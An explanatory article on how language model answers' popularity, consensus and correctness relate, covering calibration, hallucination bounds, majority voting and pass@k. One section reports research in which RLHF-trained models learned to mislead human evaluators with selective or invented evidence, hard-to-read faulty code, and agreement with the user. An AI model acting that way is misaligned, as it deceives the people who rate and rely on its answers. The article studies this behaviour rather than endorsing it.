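# Popularity, consensus and correctness in language model answers, and what they mean for learning from those answers

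## What popularity, consensus and correctness mean for a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each continuation is. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, after which it can respond to a question with text that reads like an answer. Likely answers are often correct, which is much of the reason people find these programs useful, but a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer or a low probability to a correct one.

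An answer's popularity is how common it is in some body of text, such as the training text or one model's replies to the same question. Consensus is agreement on one answer among several replies or several models. An answer is correct if it meets a standard, such as a fact, a proof or a specification, that does not depend on what any model or reader finds likely.

### From a question to a distribution of answers

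A model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Malabo" after "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is" because its training has made that word extremely likely to come next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

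A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, the software uses those numbers unchanged. At temperature 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to one, giving 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature 2, it takes square roots before rescaling, giving 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. Above zero, each reply is a sample, so the same question can get a different reply each time, as Freiberger found by asking ChatGPT one question several times.

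Readers mostly care about the final answer and not its wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three texts and one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore reduce each text to the short answer it contains before they count anything. Models that reason at length before answering need the same step, since very different chains of working can end in the same number. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write the result as

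$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,A(y)=a} \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ a complete text, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model produces that text, and $A(y)$ the final answer at the end of it. $P$ is the answer distribution: the probability of each possible final answer to one question, at one temperature. The sum runs over far too many texts to compute, so researchers estimate it by sampling. If an answer turns up in 62 of 100 samples, its probability is roughly 0.62.

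The modal answer is the one with the highest probability, which the model gives most often in the long run. It may differ from the answer at the end of the single most probable text, because many texts that are each unlikely can end in the same answer, and their combined probability can be higher.

### How training shapes the distribution

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. This objective does not depend on whether the text is true. The resulting base model imitates the statistics of its training text well but is a poor assistant. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same base model to train further. The model did not even stop at the end of an answer, and every agent had to train it to do so.

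Developers usually train a language model on example questions with good answers before they train it on human ratings. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF optimises the score directly, and correctness influences that score only through the raters' judgments, which the reward model learns to predict.

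Reinforcement learning is the general method behind that last adjustment. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of the text that led to high rewards. The reward can come from checking the answer instead of from people's tastes. For example, it can be 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches an answer key or if code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. This kind of reward makes an answer's probability depend far more on its correctness, as long as the key or tests are sound.

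### Where an answer can be popular

A model may repeat a mistake that appears often enough in its training text. Freiberger gives the example of the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, though she adds that any respectable model gets this right. Failures that start from correct text about a slightly different question are more instructive. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes small edits that people made to famous puzzles to make the solution trivial. In one of these puzzles, a hundred people take turns opening and closing a hundred lockers. Google's Gemini gave the famous answer, 10, to both the original and the edited version.

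*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) builds thirty pairs on the same principle. In one old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. Changing the second Friday to Monday removes the puzzle, so a reply about a horse would show the influence of the original riddle.

A model picks up more than frequency from its training text. In the main experiments of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared exactly twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that learned only frequency would score 50% on the paper's measure of preference for the correct version. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random, though smaller models did no better than chance.

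An answer can also be popular among one model's own samples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 every time, and the right number is 1. A majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer even if its share is under half, would have been wrong. When they asked the same model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each was plausible, meaning that it looked like a right answer. Nothing about 15 June, for instance, shows that it is wrong. How much voting can do depends largely on whether a model's errors concentrate on one answer or scatter like those dates.

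*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes self-consistency, another name for the majority vote, which samples one model many times, from cross-model consensus, which takes one answer from each of several independently trained models. Independently trained models can still make the same mistakes. In February 2026, a question circulated on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many models, asked 53 models the question once each for its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and 42 chose walking. A user who consulted several of them for a second opinion would have become more confident in the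 wrong answer.

Later models still had this weakness. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,145 tasks with a hidden impossibility of this general kind, and the best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. They had picked tasks that made a strong model fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

Human raters are the last group that an answer can please. Huang and colleagues had visitors compare two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and the model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten. That ranking is not a problem in itself, since a visitor with an everyday question has little use for competition mathematics. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that such rankings measure preference and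 do not directly measure factual accuracy. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for such comparisons, did favour factually correct answers, with a strength of 0.11, but favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) more.

Raters missed many errors even when their whole task was to spot them. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct, and offered a bonus for judging correctly. These evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before the model had any RLHF training.

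Whether an answer is correct does not depend on how popular it is. DEEPSEEK has one D no matter how many samples, models or voters give two as the answer. For some questions, such as which of two poems is better, readers' preferences may be the only standard available. Correctness as defined here also describes only the answer, not how the model reached it. Li and colleagues examined seven models whose parameters anyone can download, and only GPT-OSS-120B favoured the correct answer of driving to the car wash rather than walking. The need to bring the car shifted all seven models somewhat towards driving, but it did not determine the answer by itself in any of them. GPT-OSS-120B reached the correct answer because its initial preference for walking was weak, even for a coffee shop ten metres away, so a modest shift was enough.

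### Calibration, pass@k and maj@k

We can measure how closely popularity tracks correctness. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Confidence may be the probability of a single token (such as the letter of a multiple-choice option), a percentage that the model writes out, or the share of its samples that give the most common answer. If a model is calibrated by this last measure, then its most common answers with a 70% share are right 70% of the time.

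Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the modal answer's share of samples matches how often it is right, using 50 samples per question in more than 650 experiments. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, without reasoning first, were well calibrated. The proposed explanation is partly proved and partly conjectured. If modal answers with a 70% share were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would improve the model's predictions of text, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. This explanation does not extend to later training, and many of the models that had been through it were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning could instead make models underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, the modal answers of base models that reasoned first were almost always right, but their shares were well below 100%.

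Other measures of a model's confidence can greatly overstate its accuracy. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model assigned more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions and got 65.6% of those right. *MSQA* (2026), a test of facts from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

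*CALIBER* (2026) points out that even a perfectly calibrated model may give no help in finding its errors. For example, a model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Two more measures describe what a batch of samples contains. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Maj@k is the probability that the majority vote of k samples is correct, with ties broken at random. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) credits pass@k to Chen and colleagues (2021) and self-consistency to Wang and colleagues (2023). In practice researchers draw a larger pool of n samples and average over its subsets of size k, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) does with pools of ten. If c of the n samples are correct, then

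$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that all k samples come from the wrong ones.

A hypothetical question shows how far pass@k and maj@k can diverge. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.2. With one sample, pass@1 and maj@1 are both 0.30. With three independent samples, pass@3 is 0.66 and maj@3 is 0.28. With five, pass@5 is 0.83 and maj@5 is 0.26. Drawing more samples here raises the chance that at least one is correct but lowers the chance that the vote selects the correct answer.

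The gap is also large in real data. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples from a very small Llama model on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one sample was correct on 88% of the problems, while the majority vote was correct on 45%. Closing the gap requires a checker to recognise the right answer among the samples. A checker is anything outside the model that accepts or rejects answers, such as an answer key or a test suite.

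Many people who work with these systems nevertheless assume that more agreement means a more reliable answer, an assumption that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines. It would have helped with the birthday, where three different dates were a fair warning, but it would have done harm with the Ds in DEEPSEEK and the car wash. When is a popular answer evidence of a correct one? And what should a learner, whether a model in training or a person studying a subject, do when it isn't?

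## How training makes an answer likely without making it right

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, so the model learns common mistakes easily and rare facts with difficulty. Later stages of training remove some of the resulting errors and add others.

### Common misconceptions

Suppose that 70% of the people who write about cracking knuckles claim it causes arthritis, which is a myth, and 30% deny it. (These percentages are invented.) Pretraining minimises a quantity called the loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives the myth probability $q$ and the truth $1-q$, its loss is

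$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the myth a probability $q$ of 0.7, which is the share of writers who repeat it. A model that gave the myth a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of 1.64, and further training would push it back towards the myth. At temperature 0, a model trained to match the writers repeats the myth every time, although only 70% of them do.

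In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called this kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. Other errors occur because the model has learned the text poorly. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 (the product is 152,643), and a larger model should do better. But a larger model should also imitate superstitions better, so Lin and colleagues expected truthfulness to fall with size. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely and put them to GPT-3 and several other models at temperature 0.

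The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% includes answers like "I don't know", which counted as truthful. Only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative.

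These scores are a poor guide to everyday questions. Lin and colleagues discarded any question that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and used what they learned to write the other 380. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same phrasing but no misconception behind them. This supports imitation as the explanation for the errors, although odd phrasing could also have caused some of them.

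Larger models are no longer less truthful on this test. In January 2025 the benchmark's makers released a version with two options per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which announced it, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably scores close to humans and that even base models now seem to improve with size. Chat models did much better than base models of similar general ability, so the training that follows pretraining probably explains much of the improvement.

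It is harder to tell how far the misconceptions themselves have disappeared, because a model can do well on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA without reading the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the older version with the questions hidden. The two-option version was a response to this, but a classifier in *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) still scored 68.9% on it, where guessing gives 50%, using six superficial features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. The paper's project page adds that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is partly because the right reply to a question about a myth is often "No". But a model that had merely learned to deny anything that sounds like a myth would score well too. Namjoo and colleagues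 describe current models as approaching the human baseline, and some of that progress could come from learning to do this.

### Why a likely answer often beats one person's

Favoring the most common answer improves accuracy when mistakes are scattered. Suppose 40% of the texts that date a certain battle have it right, and the rest divide evenly among ten wrong dates, 6% each. A reader who trusts one text at random would be wrong 60% of the time, but a model that learned these frequencies exactly and always gave its most probable answer would always be right. For a similar reason, the average of many forecasts can be more accurate than most of the individual forecasters.

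A model probably does better than a simple count. Its answer depends on the surrounding words, so a question phrased like a medical journal draws on a different mix of sources from one phrased like a gossip column. Later training can also give more weight to the kinds of sources that tend to be right.

Any one person would struggle to match the breadth of what a model picks up this way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. One question asks for the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right, and few people would come close without looking things up.

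A model can learn to give an answer without weighing the evidence for it. When it answers without reasoning first, it is probably relying on what people wrote, much as most people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem rely on others to have checked the proof. This is usually reasonable, but it fails when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and it doesn't help when hardly anyone has written about the subject.

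### Facts that appear only once

A person's birthday cannot be worked out from other facts about them, so if the date was not in a model's training text, the model can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes it towards guessing, even if every sentence in that text is true. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Their argument connects producing valid text with judging whether a text is valid. Let $V$ be the set of plausible texts that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that it gives to texts in $E$. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text, and so are valid, and half are random picks from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count it as judging a text valid whenever it gives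 that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Call the share of items that it misjudges $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their share of real text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, for the same reason it tends to leave base models calibrated.

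The proof covers the two ways to misjudge a text. The first is to put an erroneous text above the threshold. The model then produces that text with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, while the text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the rate at which the model produces errors as to its error rate on the test. The second is to put a valid text below the threshold. When $\delta$ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real writing. The valid texts there can take up only a little of that probability, at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest must fall on errors.

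The bound is close to the actual error rate in a small example with 1,000 people, each equally likely to come up, and texts that only state a person's birthday. There are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, so each of those texts gets 1/365,000. That is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model misjudges the 200 valid texts among them as errors. Valid texts make up half of the test and the model misjudges a fifth of them, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.1. Since $\delta$ is 0 here, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003, or 0.197. The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

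Developers can't list the facts that their training text left out, but they can estimate how many there are. Alan Turing found that the chance of seeing something new next is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a training set are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the set. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, with $N$ training examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

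$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, this gives 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, less $\delta$. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.9, and the bound tells us nothing. The theorem treats facts seen once as a gauge of the facts never seen. It doesn't imply that a model forgets whatever it saw only once.

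The bound is close to the best possible. In the case with 100 million examples, a companion result guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 0.201. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the argument that did not include questions or the option to abstain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

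A model can avoid errors by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example answered "I don't know" about all 200 people, it would make none. But its output would no longer match the training text, so $\delta$ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

Errors can also come from how a model represents information, even when the facts are in its training data. People mention a published paper in many places, such as the author's web page and other papers' references, so most papers should appear more than once in the training data. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Poor representation also leads models to miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK, because they receive the tokens D, EEP,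 SEE and K instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, gets the count right.

Some language models of the 1980s and 1990s were more limited because they predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. If it completes equal numbers of these sentences about men and women, it must be wrong at least half the time.

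### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, yet confident errors survive it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. On most benchmarks, a correct answer earns a point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing. A random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little.

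A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For example, at $t = 0.75$ an error costs three points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

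They also tested how a safer model does under ordinary scoring. Each of the four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the answer was withheld if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the safer version lower. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when they were told that the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

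The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in current models results from it, since developers can train for other things. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores slightly lower on SimpleQA accuracy than the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors than o4-mini, which answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong.

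### Famous wrong options

In a multiple-choice question, the wrong answers may have appeared far more often in a model's training data than the right one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied whether an option's popularity makes models more likely to choose it. They measured popularity by monthly views of the option's Wikipedia page from 2015 to 2024, rescaled so that the most viewed option in each question scored 1. This measures popularity among Wikipedia's readers, but it had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probability that the models gave to the names alone, so it is a fair proxy for what they learned in training.

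The dataset contains six versions of each of 12,210 questions from four existing collections. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question. The baseline version uses three wrong options picked at random. In the "popular trap" all three are more popular than the right answer, and in the "reverse control" all three are less popular. Two other versions mix popularity levels in different ways, and in the sixth the right answer is "None of the above". In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the much-viewed Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici.

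Despite the paper's title, obscurity did not lower the 22 open models' average accuracy, which was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the trap and 43.3% in the reverse control. Abdallah and colleagues explain that some famous names are so irrelevant to the question that a model can easily rule them out.

Commercial models lost accuracy in the trap on the one collection they were tested on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. These figures need some caution, because two of the paper's numbers for Claude can't both be right under its own definitions. The right answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so every choice from the more popular half is an error. Yet the paper reports that Claude made such choices on 50.5% of the questions while getting only 41.3% wrong.

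The argument for a bias therefore depends on which wrong answers the models chose, and the test's design largely determines that. On questions that five of the models could answer without seeing any options, 99.8% of their errors in the trap went to an option more popular than the correct one, but the trap has no other kind of wrong option. The paper also reports that about 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse control. Since average accuracy was nearly equal in the two versions, there must have been about as many questions that models got right in the trap and wrong in the control.

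The failure was clearer in the version where "None of the above" was the correct answer. The open models chose it only 14.5% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. This is consistent with models favoring a familiar name even when none of the names is right, but a general tendency to avoid "None of the above" would produce the same result.

In the trap, warning four of the models that popular options may be wrong, or telling them to reason step by step, changed accuracy by about four points at most, and sometimes lowered it. The researchers' method, PopDebias, lowers the probability of each option according to its Wikipedia popularity. They tune the strength of this correction on a small set of questions with known answers. PopDebias raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always picking the least popular option would score 100% there. The 7.2-point gain in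 the baseline is a fairer measure, though even that is partly because the right answers in these collections tend to be obscure.

### Answers that persuade raters

RLHF can make answers more popular with raters without making them more correct. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raters then approve 60% of its answers overall. Raising its accuracy to 60% would raise approval to 64%. If its accuracy stayed at 50% but its wrong answers became convincing enough that raters approved 65% of them, approval would rise to 72.5%. On hard questions, persuasion may also be easier to learn than accuracy.

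Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made small models better at convincing people, but not at answering questions about long passages or writing programs. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 points for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

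*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models trained with RLHF reliably mislead users even when given harmless instructions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns researchers that this training also makes models tend to agree with whoever is asking.

Yet training on human ratings is also partly credited with the improvement on TruthfulQA, and Kalai and colleagues note that it has made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These results are compatible if the effect of ratings depends on whether raters can recognise an error. A rater can look up in seconds what happens when someone breaks a mirror, but the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed were often too short to check an answer against a long passage.

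## Voting over repeated answers from one model

Anyone who doubts a model's answer can ask the question several more times and take the most common answer, without judging any of the answers or looking anything up. This removes most mistakes that vary from one reply to the next, but it reinforces a mistake the model makes more often than it gives the right answer, such as its miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It can be hard to tell from the replies alone which has happened.

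### How a majority vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed majority voting for questions that a model answers by reasoning first. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with the question and a few worked examples, each of which ends in a phrase like "The answer is 18".
2. Draw $m$ samples at a temperature above zero.
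3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, the vote returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not.

One of Wang and colleagues' test questions asks how far apart Henry's two stops were on a 60-mile bike trip, if he first stopped after 20 miles and stopped again 15 miles before the end. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two of its samples at a higher temperature reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. Wang and colleagues expected correct answers to agree more often than wrong ones, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways and the wrong results rarely match.

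Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% at temperature 0 to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten samples. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On one set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7%. UL2, a weaker model, scored zero with and without voting when the task was to join the last letters of four words.

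The third step limits where voting is possible, because it requires telling when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, rule out voting for programs, because two programs can do the same job with very different code and there is no efficient way to check that they are equivalent. Voting also doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound. One of PaLM's samples gave the correct answer that Albany, Georgia, is not the largest Albany in the United States, but it cited slightly wrong populations.

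### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematics of voting is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. With an odd number of voters $m$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_m = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{m-j}$$

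If $p$ is above 1/2, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If $p$ is below 1/2, it falls towards 0, and a single voter does better than any larger group.

We can see why by adding two voters to an existing group. They can change the outcome only if the right option was ahead or behind by one vote and both vote against the current winner. A change from wrong to right is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as a change from right to wrong. At $p = 0.6$, each extra pair of voters therefore corrects three outcomes for every two it spoils.

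We can also limit how often the majority is wrong. About a fraction $p$ of the votes should be correct, so for the vote to fail, the actual fraction has to fall short by at least $p - 1/2$. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that such a shortfall is exponentially unlikely:

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \;\leq\; e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$$

For $p = 0.6$, this bound guarantees an error rate below 1% with 231 votes. For $p = 0.51$, the same guarantee takes about 23,000 votes, because the required number grows with the square of $1/(p-1/2)$. The bound is loose for small numbers of votes. With 25 votes and $p = 0.6$, it guarantees only an error rate below 61%, while the true rate is 15%.

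Condorcet's theorem often describes human juries poorly, because jurors hear the same lawyers and talk to each other. Repeated samples from a model satisfy the theorem's independence assumption much better, because each sample is a fresh draw from the same answer distribution as long as the model doesn't see its earlier replies. But $p$ differs between questions, and on some it is below 1/2.

Suppose every question has two options, and a model is right with probability 0.6 on 80% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest.

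| Votes | Accuracy where $p = 0.6$ | Accuracy where $p = 0.4$ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 61% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

One sample is right 56% of the time and a vote of 25 about 71%, but accuracy never exceeds 80%, however many samples are used. Condorcet's theorem implies that accuracy would approach 100% if the model were right with probability 0.56 on every question. However, 56% is only an average, and on the harder fifth of the questions, adding votes gradually turns a near coin-flip into near-certain failure. The overall score doesn't show this because it keeps rising.

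### More than two possible answers

Most questions have many possible wrong answers, and then the correct one doesn't need a majority. It wins in the long run if it is more probable than every single wrong answer, and loses if any wrong answer is more probable. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove how quickly this happens. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the correct answer, and let $p_2, \dots, p_K$ be the probabilities of the wrong ones. If $p_1$ is the largest, then

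$$\Pr(\text{vote correct}) \;\geq\; 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{-m(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

and if some wrong answer $k$ has a higher probability than $p_1$, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote correct}) \;\leq\; e^{-m(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

Single-sample accuracy does not determine whether voting raises or lowers accuracy. A model that gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1 is wrong on 70% of single samples, but a vote over 100 samples is right at least 96% of the time. The hypothetical model used earlier to compare pass@k and maj@k is also right with probability 0.3, but it gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, so a vote over 100 samples is right at most 8% of the time.

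As we draw more samples, the vote approaches the modal answer, which is the one the model gives most often. More samples make us more certain which answer that is, but have no effect on whether it is correct.

### Having the right answer and choosing it

The correct answer can appear among the samples and still lose the vote. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this happens with three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition mathematics questions. With 16 samples per question, the vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared at least once 87.7% of the time. This gap is much smaller than the one Bay and Yearick found for their very small Llama model (45% against 88%). Ma and Zhang's models are far stronger, and their 16 samples also give fewer chances of a correct answer than Bay and Yearick's 256.

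A perfect method of choosing among the samples would thus have raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. In the other 57% of cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 samples was right, so choosing differently could not have helped.

Ma and Zhang also tried to correct the vote without an answer key. They drew eight more solutions from the same model and replaced the original answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This changed only 1% of the votes and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When the original vote was wrong, no answer got five votes from the new solutions in 60% of cases, and the new solutions confirmed the wrong answer in 31%. A separate test raised accuracy by 0.1 points. In that test, a model judged its own five leading answers, and the vote changed only if the model unanimously rejected the winner and unanimously accepted one alternative.

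Correcting the vote worked better when the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer and a computer ran them. Requiring six of the programs to agree corrected 2.6 votes per hundred and made no correct votes wrong. There is only weak evidence that more thinking by the same model can improve on its own vote, at least for these models and questions. Running a program adds something that more text does not, although a program that runs may still solve the wrong problem.

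### Agreement as a sign of correctness

The share of samples that gave the winning answer also serves as a measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose with this share, and suggested treating a low share as a warning. Others have since gone further and treated a high share as a reason to trust an answer.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this on 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants used three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano) and drew 50 samples for each question. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

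The winning answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed on it, but the relationship was not close. Over twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the winning answer's share of samples and whether it was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Because correctness has only two values, the correlation can be below 1 even if every right answer has a larger share than every wrong one. In that case it would be 0.87 if half the winning answers were right and no two shares were equal. For every model, the correlations were higher on AIME than on GPQA, as we would expect if wrong answers can scatter over about a thousand numbers on AIME but only three letters on GPQA.

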